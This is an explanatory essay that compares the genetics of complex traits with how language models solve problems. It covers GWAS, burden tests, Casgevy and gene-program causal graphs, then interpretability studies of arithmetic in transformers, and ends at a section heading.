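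The geneticists Elliot Gershon and Ney Alliey-Rodriguez had pointed out that if doctors diagnose several diseases with different causes as schizophrenia, a GWAS will combine the genes for all of them. Boyle and colleagues agreed that this could make the disorder look more complex than it is, but doubted that merging a few diseases could account for the number of genes involved. If schizophrenia were five diseases with 200 genes each, the total would be at most 1,000 genes, or about 5 percent of the protein-coding genes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* supports their doubt by reporting that even the level of urate, a single substance in the blood, can be hugely polygenic.

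This reply counters the idea that schizophrenia is a handful of hidden diseases, but not the possibility that hundreds or thousands of genes act directly on risk, in different combinations in different patients. Liu and colleagues themselves come close to this possibility when they guess that schizophrenia has a very large number of core genes. The more core genes there are, the less the distinction between core and peripheral genes simplifies the explanation.

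Xin He, another commentator, suggested that variants might change the overall state of a cell, which might then affect the disease without core genes playing any special role. Boyle and colleagues considered this plausible and compatible with their account. But if most variants act this way, the heritability would still be spread over the whole genome, so the spread alone is not evidence that core genes exist.

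### Attempts to test the model

One way to look for core genes is to search for the convergence that the omnigenic model predicts. *Genome-wide aggregated trans-effects on risk of type 1 diabetes* describes a method in which researchers add up the effects of all known trans variants on the expression of one gene, much as they would calculate a polygenic score, and test whether the total is associated with the disease. If the model is right, the association should generally be stronger for these combined trans effects than for the gene's cis variants.

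In 2024, Natália Ružičková and colleagues published a quantitative omnigenic model and applied it to yeast, whose regulatory network biologists know far better than the human one. In the model, a variant's effect spreads from gene to gene along the network's known links. The model predicted gene expression about as well as a conventional association model, with hundreds of times fewer parameters, and it gave a possible path for each effect. This is good evidence that effects can spread through a network as the omnigenic model requires. But the traits were gene expression levels in a single-celled organism, so the study did not test the long route from gene expression to a psychiatric disorder.

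Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025), in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, tested the idea in human cells. They worked mainly on ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, and used schizophrenia and coronary artery disease for comparison. Because nobody has a complete list of core genes, they first had to predict them. They trained a neural network on 379 genes in which mutations cause single-gene disorders resembling ulcerative colitis, then used it to find other genes with similar GWAS signals, expression and network connections. They classified the training genes and the most confident predictions, 693 genes in total, as core, and 16,117 others as peripheral.

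They then used published experiments in which researchers had reduced or increased the activity of thousands of genes, one at a time, and measured how the expression of other genes changed. In a cell line from the colon, about a third of these interventions changed the expression of the core genes, as a group, differently from that of the peripheral genes, compared with almost none for random sets of genes. The proportion was also close to a third for the predicted core genes of schizophrenia and coronary artery disease, but the interventions were mostly different ones. About 70 percent of the interventions had such an effect for at least one of the three diseases.

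These results support the claim that changes all over the genome affect core genes, but the way the core genes were chosen weakens this evidence. The neural network identified them from regulatory links and expression data, and they had more connections than average. Well-connected genes may respond to more interventions whether or not they have anything to do with the disease, so a fairer comparison would use peripheral genes with as many connections. Some of the network's other results are also hard to interpret, such as the unusual importance it gave, for schizophrenia, to regulatory links in the colon, stomach and vagina. Ratajczak and colleagues suggest a connection with the microbes that live there, but the gene-expression data may not be detailed enough for an organ as complex as the brain.

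The experiments also don't answer the question that the variance calculation depends on. Core genes shifted together as a group, but 87 percent of the response patterns were uncorrelated, so different core genes responded most strongly each time. To calculate the effect on the disease, researchers would need to know whether higher expression of each core gene raises or lowers the risk. Ratajczak and colleagues therefore describe their evidence as qualitative.

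They also used another neural network to simulate what happens when two genes change at once. Pairs of core genes were over-represented among those whose joint effect differed most from the sum of their separate effects. In some pairs, the two genes had largely the same effect, while in others they together produced a new pattern of expression. This is a form of epistasis, which the formula of Liu and colleagues leaves out. However, the network was trained on experiments that covered only 115 genes and greatly increased their activity, while a typical common variant changes a gene's activity only slightly. Ratajczak and colleagues point out that the effects of such small changes might still be additive. Similarly, switching off two components of a neural network completely may reveal interactions that play little part in its normal operation.

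## Urate and red blood cells: how far mechanism has been recovered

The omnigenic model is hard to test on schizophrenia without a list of its core genes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong et al., 2021) therefore examines three substances in the blood whose biology was already well known. If thousands of small effects make a mechanistic explanation impossible, that should be clearest for traits like these, because ignorance of the basic biology could not be the reason for a failure to explain them.

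### Three blood substances with known biology

The first substance is urate, a waste product that causes gout when there is too much of it. The second is IGF-1, a protein through which growth hormone makes tissues grow. The third is testosterone, which the researchers analysed separately in women and men. All the participants were white British members of the UK Biobank.

| Trait | People | Separate associations | Where many of the strongest associations fell |
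|---|---|---|---|
| Urate | 318,526 | 222 | Genes for proteins that carry urate through the kidney |
| IGF-1 | 317,114 | 354 | Genes in the chain from growth hormone to IGF-1 |
| Testosterone, women | 142,778 | 79 | Genes for making steroid hormones |
| Testosterone, men | 146,339 | 127 | The gene for a protein that binds testosterone, and genes for hormone synthesis and for signals between brain and testes |

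The strongest associations made biological sense, which is unusual for a GWAS. Of the ten genes known to help move urate between blood and urine, eight lay within 100,000 DNA letters of an association. The other two code for proteins that don't carry urate themselves. Earlier GWAS had helped to identify some of the eight, which makes the overlap slightly less impressive. Genes for producing urate were only about twice as likely as other genes to lie near an association. People's urate levels therefore seem to differ mainly because their kidneys handle urate differently, and less because their bodies make different amounts.

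For testosterone, the genetic correlation between the sexes was about zero, so the variants that raise it in men are mostly not the ones that raise it in women. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues could explain this surprising result with physiology that endocrinologists had long known. In men, the brain signals the testes to make testosterone and reduces the signal when the level is high. In women, about half of the testosterone comes from the adrenal glands, which this feedback loop does not control. Variants in genes for the loop were associated with testosterone levels only in men.

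These pathways nevertheless account for little of the heritability. The region around the urate transporter gene *SLC2A9* accounts for 20 percent of the heritability of urate that common SNPs can explain. Apart from that region, the core pathways account for between 1 and 11 percent, depending on the trait. Even for urate, roughly 70 percent lies outside the core pathways.

To estimate how many variants make up this background, the researchers first estimated the share of all SNPs associated with each trait, including through linkage disequilibrium. The share was 45 to 50 percent, except for testosterone in women, where it was 30 percent. They then simulated traits with different numbers of causal variants to find which number best reproduced the real data. The best fit ranged from about 4,000 variants for testosterone to 12,000 for urate, compared with 80,000 for height. These estimates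 are probably too low, because the simulations spread causal variants evenly over the genome, and if the variants cluster, it takes more of them to match the data. A second method that allowed for a wider mix of effect sizes gave roughly three times as many for the blood substances.

Thousands of variants appear to affect urate through a single organ, the kidney. SNPs in DNA that regulates genes in the kidney accounted for 29 times as much heritability as the average SNP. Regulatory DNA from other tissues also had an excess, but most of it disappeared when Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues left out regions that are active in the kidney too. A common explanation for such large numbers of variants is that a trait like diabetes combines several processes in different organs, each with its own genes. Urate is evidence against this as a general explanation. The omnigenic model predicts this result,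 but they could not check whether the effects reach the transporters through regulatory networks, because nobody had mapped such networks in kidney cells on a large enough scale.

They also looked for epistasis, but found no sign of it among the 77 SNPs most strongly associated with IGF-1 and only a weak sign among 38 for urate. IGF-1 had seemed a promising place to look because many of its strongest associations fall in one pathway, and biologists often find interactions when they disrupt two genes in the same pathway. Additive statistics can therefore describe the differences between people well even when the biology is a chain of steps that depend on each other.

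### Fetal haemoglobin and a gene-editing therapy

In one case, researchers followed a GWAS association through to a treatment. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, has a fetal and an adult form. Around birth, the body stops making γ-globin, a part of the fetal form, and makes β-globin instead. Mutations in the β-globin gene, *HBB*, cause sickle cell disease and β-thalassaemia, which are severe blood disorders. Some people keep making fetal haemoglobin as adults, and those who also carry these mutations have milder symptoms, according to *Clinical Trial Landscape of Gene-Edited Autologous Hematopoietic Stem Cells for Hemoglobinopathies*. Doctors therefore had good reason to want to switch fetal haemoglobin back on.

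In 2007, GWAS linked fetal haemoglobin levels to variants in the gene *BCL11A*. Its protein turned out to repress fetal haemoglobin in the cells that develop into adult red blood cells. According to *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation*, inactivating the gene in mice reversed the effects of sickle cell disease. *Editing GWAS* explains that some of the associated SNPs lie in an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity. This enhancer works only in developing red blood cells.

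The therapy that came out of this work, sold as Casgevy, uses the following chain of causes:

1. Doctors collect blood stem cells from the patient and cut the enhancer with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
2. The cut destroys a site where a protein called GATA1 normally binds to activate *BCL11A*.
3. The edited cells return to the patient, and the red blood cells that develop from them make less BCL11A.
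4. With less BCL11A to repress it, the γ-globin gene becomes active again, and the cells make fetal haemoglobin.

*Base and Prime Editing Technologies for Blood Disorders* describes the first two patients a year after treatment. The one with thalassaemia no longer needed transfusions, and the one with sickle cell disease no longer had painful crises, which occur when blocked blood vessels starve tissue of oxygen. Regulators have since approved the therapy for both diseases, but it is not a complete correction. *Multiplex base editing of BCL11A regulatory elements to treat sickle cell disease* notes that fetal haemoglobin levels varied between patients in the clinical study, and that the sickle cell patients still had a lot of sickle haemoglobin.

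Cutting the enhancer rather than *BCL11A* itself matters because the gene also functions in the immune system and the developing brain, and mutations that disable it can cause neurodevelopmental disorders. The enhancer works only in red-cell precursors, so cutting it leaves those other functions intact. The GWAS had in effect identified a safe place to intervene, because natural variants in the enhancer change fetal haemoglobin in people who are otherwise healthy.

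Much of this was possible because fetal haemoglobin, unlike height, depends heavily on a few regions. *A Small Key for a Heavy Door* names *BCL11A*, the β-globin region itself, and a region between the genes *HBS1L* and *MYB*. Large effects are easy to detect. A GWAS would need about 300 people for an even chance of finding a variant that explained 10 percent of the variance, but roughly 120,000 for a height variant that adds 1.43 mm. Large effects also leave researchers with a handful of regions to investigate instead of thousands, and make it easier to see in the laboratory whether an intervention has worked.

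*BCL11A* had three advantages besides its effect size. Doctors already knew that more fetal haemoglobin would help, the gene acts on the γ-globin gene without a long chain of intermediate steps, and blood stem cells are among the few cells that doctors can take out, edit and put back. A common variant that affects schizophrenia has none of these advantages.

### Associations without a regulatory explanation

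For most associations, researchers can't complete the first step, showing that the variant changes the activity of a particular gene. *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function* (Connally and colleagues, 2022) tested how often this step works, using genes that almost certainly affect the trait. It covered seven traits: height, two kinds of cholesterol, type 2 diabetes, breast cancer and two inflammatory bowel diseases. For each trait, it listed genes in which protein-altering variants are known to affect the trait or cause a severe form of it, which gave 220 gene-trait pairs in total.

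Of these genes, 147 lay within a million DNA letters of a GWAS association for the same trait, compared with 43 expected by chance. Most of the 147 are therefore probably the genes through which the nearby variants act. In a relevant tissue, 134 of them also had an expression quantitative trait locus (eQTL), a variant associated with how much RNA cells make from a gene.

If a variant affects a trait by changing how active a gene normally is, the same variant should produce both the association with the trait and the association with the gene's activity. Colocalization methods test for this. Connally and colleagues applied three of them, which together supported only 18 of the original 220 genes, or 8 percent. Transcriptome-wide association studies test whether a gene's genetically predicted activity is correlated with the trait. This approach picked out 4 of the 220 genes in relevant tissues.

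*LDLR* encodes the receptor that removes LDL cholesterol from the blood, and mutations that damage the receptor cause very high cholesterol. Common variants near the gene are also associated with cholesterol levels, but they are different from the nearby variants associated with the gene's activity. The obvious explanation, that they affect cholesterol by changing the gene's activity, therefore fails.

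The variants do seem to act through some kind of gene regulation. For 37 genes, Connally and colleagues could narrow a nearby association down to a specific variant with high confidence. In 25 of these cases, the variant lay in DNA that appears to regulate genes in a relevant tissue, but it had a matching effect on the gene's activity in only 5 of the 25. They call this gap "missing regulation" and suspect that many variants matter only in a particular type of cell, at a particular stage of development, or while a cell is responding to something. Most eQTL data come from blended samples of adult tissue and would miss such effects.

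Later work has recovered more of the mechanism, but not all of it. *Functional dissection of complex trait variants at single-nucleotide resolution* tested 221,412 candidate variants in five cell types and identified 13,121 that change how strongly a piece of DNA drives gene activity. The test attaches short DNA fragments to an artificial gene, so it can show that a variant has a regulatory effect but not which of a person's own genes it affects.

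Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,526 GWAS in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*. They found that colocalization with an eQTL, used alone, identified only 21.8 percent of the correct genes, and 65.1 percent of the genes it picked were wrong. A machine-learning model that combined this evidence with distance, protein changes and other data reduced the share of wrong picks to 11.5 percent. However, 81 percent of the model's picks were the gene nearest to the association. Almost half of those had no support from a protein change or from data on RNA or protein levels, and even a correct pick doesn't explain what the variant does.

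### Burden tests: starting from disabled genes

Researchers can avoid the problem of matching variants to genes by studying variants that clearly disable a gene. These loss-of-function variants might, for example, introduce a premature stop signal, so the cell can't make the full protein. Most are too rare to test separately. If 50 variants can disable a gene and each occurs in one person in 100,000, a study of 450,000 people will include only four or five carriers of each, but about 225 in total.

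A loss-of-function burden test treats all these variants as one:

trait = constant + γ × (disabled copies of the gene) + corrections for age, sex and ancestry + residual

The slope γ estimates how much losing one working copy of a gene changes the trait. With about 18,500 genes to test, the usual threshold is a *p*-value of 0.05 ÷ 18,500, or 2.7×10⁻⁶. Unlike most GWAS associations, the result identifies a gene and shows whether losing a copy raises or lowers the trait.

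*Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compared burden tests and GWAS for 209 traits in the UK Biobank and found that they often rank different genes highest. Only 480 of 1,852 burden genes, or 26 percent, fell in the regions around top GWAS associations. Even that figure overstates the overlap, because the regions were wide and a burden gene anywhere in one counted as a match.

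For height, the gene *NPR2* ranked second in the burden test, but the region containing it ranked 243rd in the GWAS. Mutations in *NPR2* are a known cause of short stature. The region containing *HHIP* ranked third in the GWAS, with *p*-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but the gene had essentially no signal in the burden test. *HHIP* plausibly affects height, because its protein interacts with others that control limb formation.

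### Importance and specificity

Spence and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating two meanings of "this gene matters for height". A gene's importance is the square of its effect on the trait. Its specificity is that importance as a share of its importance for all traits that affect survival and reproduction:

specificity for trait 1 = γ₁² ÷ (γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃² + …)

Suppose one gene works only in growing bone, while another is active throughout the body and affects height and four other traits equally:

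| | Bone gene | Widely acting gene |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on height | 1 | 2 |
| Effect on each of four other traits | 0 | 2 |
| Importance for height | 1 | 4 |
| Importance for all traits together | 1 | 20 |
| Specificity for height | 1 | 0.2 |

The widely acting gene is four times as important for height, yet a burden test will give the bone gene the higher rank. The reason is natural selection:

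1. The expected strength of the signal is proportional to γ₁² × *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the combined frequency of the loss-of-function variants.
2. Selection keeps these variants rare. For genes under strong selection, *p*(1−*p*) is proportional to μ*L* ÷ *s*. Here μ is the mutation rate per DNA letter, *L* is the number of positions where a mutation would disable the gene, and *s* is the strength of selection against carriers.
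3. If selection favours average values of most traits, *s* is roughly the gene's importance for all traits together.
4. The signal is therefore proportional to μ*L* times the gene's specificity.

In the example, selection makes disabled copies of the widely acting gene one-twentieth as common as those of the bone gene. Losing the widely acting gene has twice the effect on height, but its signal for height is only a fifth as large (4 ÷ 20).

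The third step is an assumption, but the data support it. Across 27 traits, genes under stronger selection had larger effects on average. Spence and colleagues could not measure specificity directly, so as a proxy they used how concentrated a gene's activity is in the tissue relevant to a trait. Genes with more concentrated activity had stronger burden signals, as the theory predicts.

A GWAS follows the same rule but ranks variants instead of genes. A variant can be specific to height even if the gene it acts on is not, for instance by changing the gene's activity only in growing bone. So a GWAS can detect widely acting genes that a burden test misses, and Spence and colleagues suspect that many of these genes have roles in development. *BCL11A* seems a good example. Losing the gene altogether affects the brain, but variants in its red-cell enhancer mainly affect haemoglobin.

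Both rankings also depend on things unrelated to the trait. A long gene has more positions where a mutation can disable it, so it has more carriers and a stronger burden signal. GWAS rankings depend on allele frequencies, which drift at random. A variant at a frequency of 40 percent explains about six times as much variance as one with the same effect at 4 percent. In simulations, the more important variants were ranked in largely random order. Spence and colleagues recommend adding up the heritability from all the variants that act through a gene. If a gene is important, even variants that change it only slightly will contribute, so the total is a better guide to its importance than the single strongest association.

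The distinction also applies to neural networks, though Spence and colleagues don't discuss them. If ablating a component ruins a model's arithmetic, the component may be specific to arithmetic, or the model may need it for almost everything.

### Genetic support for drug targets

Drug companies can use the association between a gene and a disease without knowing how the gene acts. Only about one in ten drug projects that enter clinical trials ends in an approved drug, so even modestly better choices of targets would be valuable.

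In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) compiled 29,476 pairs, each consisting of a drug's target gene and the disease the drug was meant to treat. They counted a pair as genetically supported if human genetic data linked the gene to that disease or a very similar trait, which was true of 7.3 percent. Among pairs that reached clinical trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to an approved drug. The figure was 3.7 when the support came from single-gene disorders, probably in part because the responsible gene is clearer in those cases.

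The size of the genetic effect made no detectable difference. This is not so surprising, because a common variant may change a gene's activity by only a few percent, while a drug can block the gene's protein almost completely. The usual example is *HMGCR*, which encodes the protein that statins block to lower cholesterol. A small effect in a GWAS may therefore reflect how little the variant changes the gene's activity more than how much the gene matters to the trait.

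Most of the genetic support was found only after work on the drug had begun, so the 2.6 figure mostly describes how well genetics would have predicted success. King, Davis and Degner had earlier found a more than twofold advantage where the causal gene was clear (*Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, 2019). For single-gene disorders, the advantage also held when they used older genetic evidence to predict later approvals.

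The reverse inference, from an association to a drug, is much weaker. Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of the 19 genes linked to single-gene forms of type 2 diabetes are targets of approved drugs. Of the 217 genes that GWAS had linked to the disease before 2020, only one was the target of an approved drug without also having support from a single-gene form. Of the 645 genes added since then, two were. Genetic evidence helps to choose between targets already under consideration, but most genes identified by GWAS have not led to drugs, and to that extent Goldstein's worry about long lists was justified.

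Specificity could help shorten the list, because a drug against a gene with few other functions should have fewer side effects. Tsepilov and colleagues found that genes associated with very many diseases were over-represented among the targets of drug projects stopped for safety reasons. But the highest success rate, 4.8 times that of the comparison group, was for genes that had support from a protein-altering variant and were linked to diseases in two to five areas of medicine, not for the most specific genes.

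### From gene knockdowns to gene programs

Drug developers often need only a gene's name and the direction of its effect, but biologists also want to know how the gene produces that effect. Mineto Ota, quoted in Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, compares the usual association to a map that shows a starting point and a destination but no roads between them. NYU Langone's *Study Clarifies How Genetic Findings Should Be Used to Understand Disease* reports that researchers hope to fill such gaps by combining GWAS and burden tests with experiments on cells.

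Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) did this for red blood cells in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*. Their experimental data came from *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle and colleagues, 2022). In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use a version of CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene in each cell, then measure the RNA from thousands of genes in each cell separately. Replogle's team targeted nearly 10,000 genes in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells, with a median of 166 usable cells per gene.

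Because K562 comes from a cancer of red-cell precursors, Ota's team first checked which traits it could represent. They compared 468 traits and found that variants in the DNA regions accessible in K562 contributed extra heritability only to red-cell traits. They chose three of these:

- mean corpuscular haemoglobin, the average amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell;
- red cell distribution width, which measures how much a person's red blood cells vary in size;
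- the immature reticulocyte fraction, the share of newly released red blood cells that are still at an early stage.

Their analysis of haemoglobin per cell went as follows.

Burden tests on about 455,000 people estimated γ, the effect on the trait of losing one copy of a given gene. Many of these estimates are very noisy, so the researchers improved them with a statistical model using information from similar genes.

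*HBA1* encodes part of adult haemoglobin. If reducing another gene's activity lowers the activity of *HBA1*, people who lack a working copy of that gene should have less haemoglobin per cell. Across 9,498 genes, effects on *HBA1* in K562 cells correlated with effects on haemoglobin per cell in people, and the correlation was stronger for *HBA1* than for any other gene active in K562. Of the ten genes with the largest effects on haemoglobin in people, seven had a detectable effect on *HBA1* in the cells, all in the predicted direction.

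The researchers thought it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out the complete network of gene-to-gene links from these data, so they instead used non-negative matrix factorization to find 60 programs, sets of genes whose activity tends to rise and fall together. The method approximates each cell's RNA measurements as a weighted sum of the programs, with no negative weights. Each program was enriched for genes with a known common function, such as making haemoglobin or copying DNA.

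The effect of each gene *x* on each program *P*, written β(*x*→*P*), is the difference in the program's activity between cells in which *x* was knocked down and untreated cells.

**Effects of programs on the trait.** They measured these in two ways. One was the average γ of the genes that make up the program. The other came from the program's regulators, the genes that change its activity when knocked down, and used all the programs jointly:

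γ(*x*) ≈ *w*₁β(*x*→1) + *w*₂β(*x*→2) + … + a correction for natural selection on the gene

The weight *w* is the estimated effect of a program's activity on the trait. The best model for haemoglobin per cell included the regulators of only three programs: haemoglobin synthesis, autophagy (in which a cell breaks down its own parts), and the G2/M stage of the cell cycle (when a cell prepares to divide and then divides). It also included the member genes of five programs, one for haemoglobin synthesis and four for the cell cycle.

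The result is a causal graph with arrows from genes to programs and from programs to the trait. For 59 genes with strong effects, the graph gave the right direction of effect in 43 cases, whereas guessing would be right in about 30. The researchers also rebuilt the model repeatedly, each time leaving out one gene and predicting the direction of its effect. These predictions were still clearly better than chance, but far from reliable for any one gene.

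### What the graph explains

*SUPT5H* has one of the largest effects of any gene on haemoglobin per cell, and losing a copy can cause a form of thalassaemia. Its protein helps cells copy DNA into RNA, a general function that doesn't explain why red blood cells are so sensitive to its loss. In the K562 data, knocking the gene down reduces haemoglobin synthesis and increases both autophagy and the G2/M program. According to the model, each of these three changes lowers haemoglobin per cell, so the effects add up.

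The same reasoning explains why some regulators have weak effects. Ota and colleagues identified one set of genes that normally represses both autophagy and G2/M, and another that represses autophagy but promotes G2/M. Losing a gene from the first set lowers haemoglobin through both programs, while losing a gene from the second set lowers it through autophagy but raises it through G2/M. The average effect in people was about three times as large for the first set.

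The graph also accounts for relationships between traits. Most genes that raise haemoglobin per cell also make red blood cells more uniform in size, because autophagy and the cell cycle affect haemoglobin per cell and variation in size in opposite directions. The model correctly predicted opposite effects for 14 of 16 such genes. *CAD* and *CALR* are exceptions, since losing a copy of either raises both haemoglobin per cell and variation in size. In the model, haemoglobin per cell rises because both genes normally restrain haemoglobin synthesis, and variation in size rises because both also restrain a separate program that maintains immature precursor cells. A genetic correlation between the traits would only have shown that most genes affect them in opposite directions.

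A program's name does not always show how its genes affect a trait. The regulators of the autophagy program were more strongly correlated with haemoglobin per cell than those of any other program, but losing the program's own genes had no average effect. Ota and colleagues conclude that the activity of those genes is a marker of the process and not a link in the causal chain. Measuring only which programs were active would have misled the researchers about the role of these genes. In the program for S phase, when a cell copies its DNA, regulators and member genes had opposite effects. Knocking down regulators changed how long cells spent in S phase. Knocking down the program's own genes hardly changed that but made the cells grow more slowly, and slower division leads to larger red blood cells with more haemoglobin.

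### The cost of one cell line

The experiment works only for traits that depend on cells like K562. Effects in the cell line barely correlated with effects in people for lymphocyte and eosinophil counts, although these white blood cells also develop in the bone marrow. Traits such as IGF-1 and body mass index did show correlations, but these seem to come from genes for cell growth and division that many tissues share. A similar graph for urate would probably need an experiment in kidney cells, and one for schizophrenia would need several types of brain cells, perhaps at several stages of development.

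Even for red blood cells, K562 is an imperfect substitute. *HBA1* is the only adult haemoglobin gene that is highly active in K562, so the data provide little information about how cells regulate β-globin, the part of haemoglobin that is faulty in sickle cell disease. The measurements also cover only RNA, and some important processes may not show up clearly in RNA. The model also treats all the genes in a program as if they had the same function.

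The graph's biggest omission is common variants. The GWAS of haemoglobin per cell found 634 separate associations. Many lie near genes in the relevant programs, but they cluster around the regulators much less than burden-test genes do. Among the 200 strongest regulators of *HBA1*, burden-test genes were over-represented with an odds ratio of 6.3, compared with 2.1 for GWAS genes. Ota and colleagues therefore built the graph from burden tests alone. Losing half of a gene's output also resembles a laboratory knockdown more closely than the slight change from a typical common variant does.

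Mechanism has therefore been recovered for programs, and for some genes that strongly affect them. The graph gives a reason why people with only one working copy of *SUPT5H* have too little haemoglobin in their red blood cells, but it doesn't explain a typical association among the 634 common ones. Those are as hard to trace to a mechanism as the associations for height.

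## Arithmetic and Othello: language models that use many heuristics

Researchers had to knock down thousands of genes in living cells to trace red-cell traits through gene programs. A similar experiment on a neural network is far easier, because researchers can overwrite any activation directly. Arithmetic and the board game Othello are good test cases because each has a short procedure that always gives the right answer. Researchers can therefore check whether a network has learned that procedure, another one, or only a collection of rules of thumb.

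### A network with a clean algorithm

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons on 30 percent of all such sums. It memorised them first, and only much later in training did it answer the remaining sums correctly. By then it was using the following algorithm:

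1. It places each number on five circles. On circle *k*, moving from one number to the next means turning by *k*/113 of a full circle.
2. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* to get the position of *a* + *b*, using the trigonometric identities that students learn at school.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score by adding up five waves:

score of *c* ≈ Σαₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

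At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. If the five weights αₖ are all 1, the answer 7 scores 5 for 100 + 20, while 8 scores about −2 because most of its cosines are negative. The formula explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved them slightly.

This is as close as a network comes to PKU, because researchers can follow a short chain from input to output. Yet the algorithm is spread over most of the network. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Someone who only ablated neurons one at a time could easily mistake this for a polygenic trait, because they would see hundreds of small contributions and no order.

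The number of parts therefore depends on the unit of analysis. Modular multiplication once seemed to need nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain after a transformation suited to multiplication, and that the network in effect turns multiplication into addition. Even for modular addition, one explanation doesn't fit every network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings have produced different circuits.

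### Finding the neurons that do arithmetic

Models trained on ordinary text learn arithmetic as one skill among many. Nikankin and colleagues studied four such models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) using bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to give the answer as the next token, without writing any steps. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers and solved 84 to 97 percent of the problems, depending on the operation.

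The researchers used activation patching to find the relevant components. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's activation with its activation on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the probability of 158 should fall and the probability of 38 should rise. They averaged this effect over many pairs of problems.

Only a few attention heads matter. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. From about layer 16 onwards, a linear probe at that position can read the correct answer, so the neurons in the later layers must produce it.

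The researchers then kept only the circuit they had found, replaced every other component's activation with its average over many problems, and measured faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) ÷ (intact model − everything averaged)

Each term is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. Faithfulness ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Faithfulness differs from accuracy because a correct answer that scores slightly lower than a wrong one still counts almost in full.

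In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough for high faithfulness. That is about 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each of the four operations, and these sets overlap only partly.

### Matching neurons to heuristics

By looking at when these neurons were active, Nikankin and colleagues identified several types of heuristic:

- **Range:** an operand or the result lies between two values, such as 150 and 180.
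- **Remainder:** an operand or the result leaves a particular remainder, as when the first operand is even.
- **Digit pattern:** an operand or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons favour the answer 0.
- **Several results:** the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers. The researchers used this type only for division.

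An algorithm then compared each neuron with each heuristic. If a heuristic applied to 1,000 problems, the algorithm counted how many of them were among the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active. For neurons that promote answers directly, it also factored in how much they raised the score of the correct answer. An overlap of at least 60 percent counted as a match, and one neuron could match several heuristics. The researchers classified 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation this way.

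The 91 percent is less impressive for broad heuristics than for narrow ones. Half of all first operands are even, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still reach an overlap of about 50 percent. For a rule about the last digit, the chance overlap would be only about 10 percent. The long list of candidates also gave every neuron many opportunities to match something, since it included 83 remainder rules for each operand and 83 for the result.

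### How the heuristics add up to 158

One of the neurons, in layer 24, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. It can't pick out 158 by itself. The table adds three made-up rules of the kinds described above and, for simplicity, gives each of the four rules one point.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 4 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
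|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 154 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule gives a point to many numbers, but only 158 gets a point from all four. Without the remainder rule, 158 would still win, by 3 points to 2. Without the rule about the final 8, it would tie with 150 and 154. In the real model, the contributions differ in size and many more neurons take part.

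The neurons' contributions add up, like the effects of genetic variants in a polygenic score, and their size matters more than their number. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons together raised the score of the correct answer slightly less.

The table shows which results a neuron responds to, such as those between 150 and 180, but not how the neuron can respond to them before the model has given the result. Part of the explanation is that neurons in the first layer detect properties of the separate numbers, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8. Attention heads bring this information together, and later neurons respond to combinations of it.

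### Switching heuristics off

Two ablation experiments tested whether the heuristics cause the correct answers. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons for a single heuristic. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applied, and usually fell less on other problems. One reader objects in published notes that this test is partly circular, because the researchers had chosen the neurons for being active on those problems. The result does show that the neurons' activity affects the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the researchers described the heuristics correctly.

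In the other experiment, the researchers took individual problems, listed the heuristics that should apply to each, and switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers could therefore predict from the numbers in a problem which few hundred neurons the model would need to solve it. A polygenic score cannot similarly predict which genes a trait depends on in one person.

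Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check when the heuristics appeared. They found the heuristics in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and saw no sign that these had replaced a different method.

### Two routes to 95, and the same sum in words

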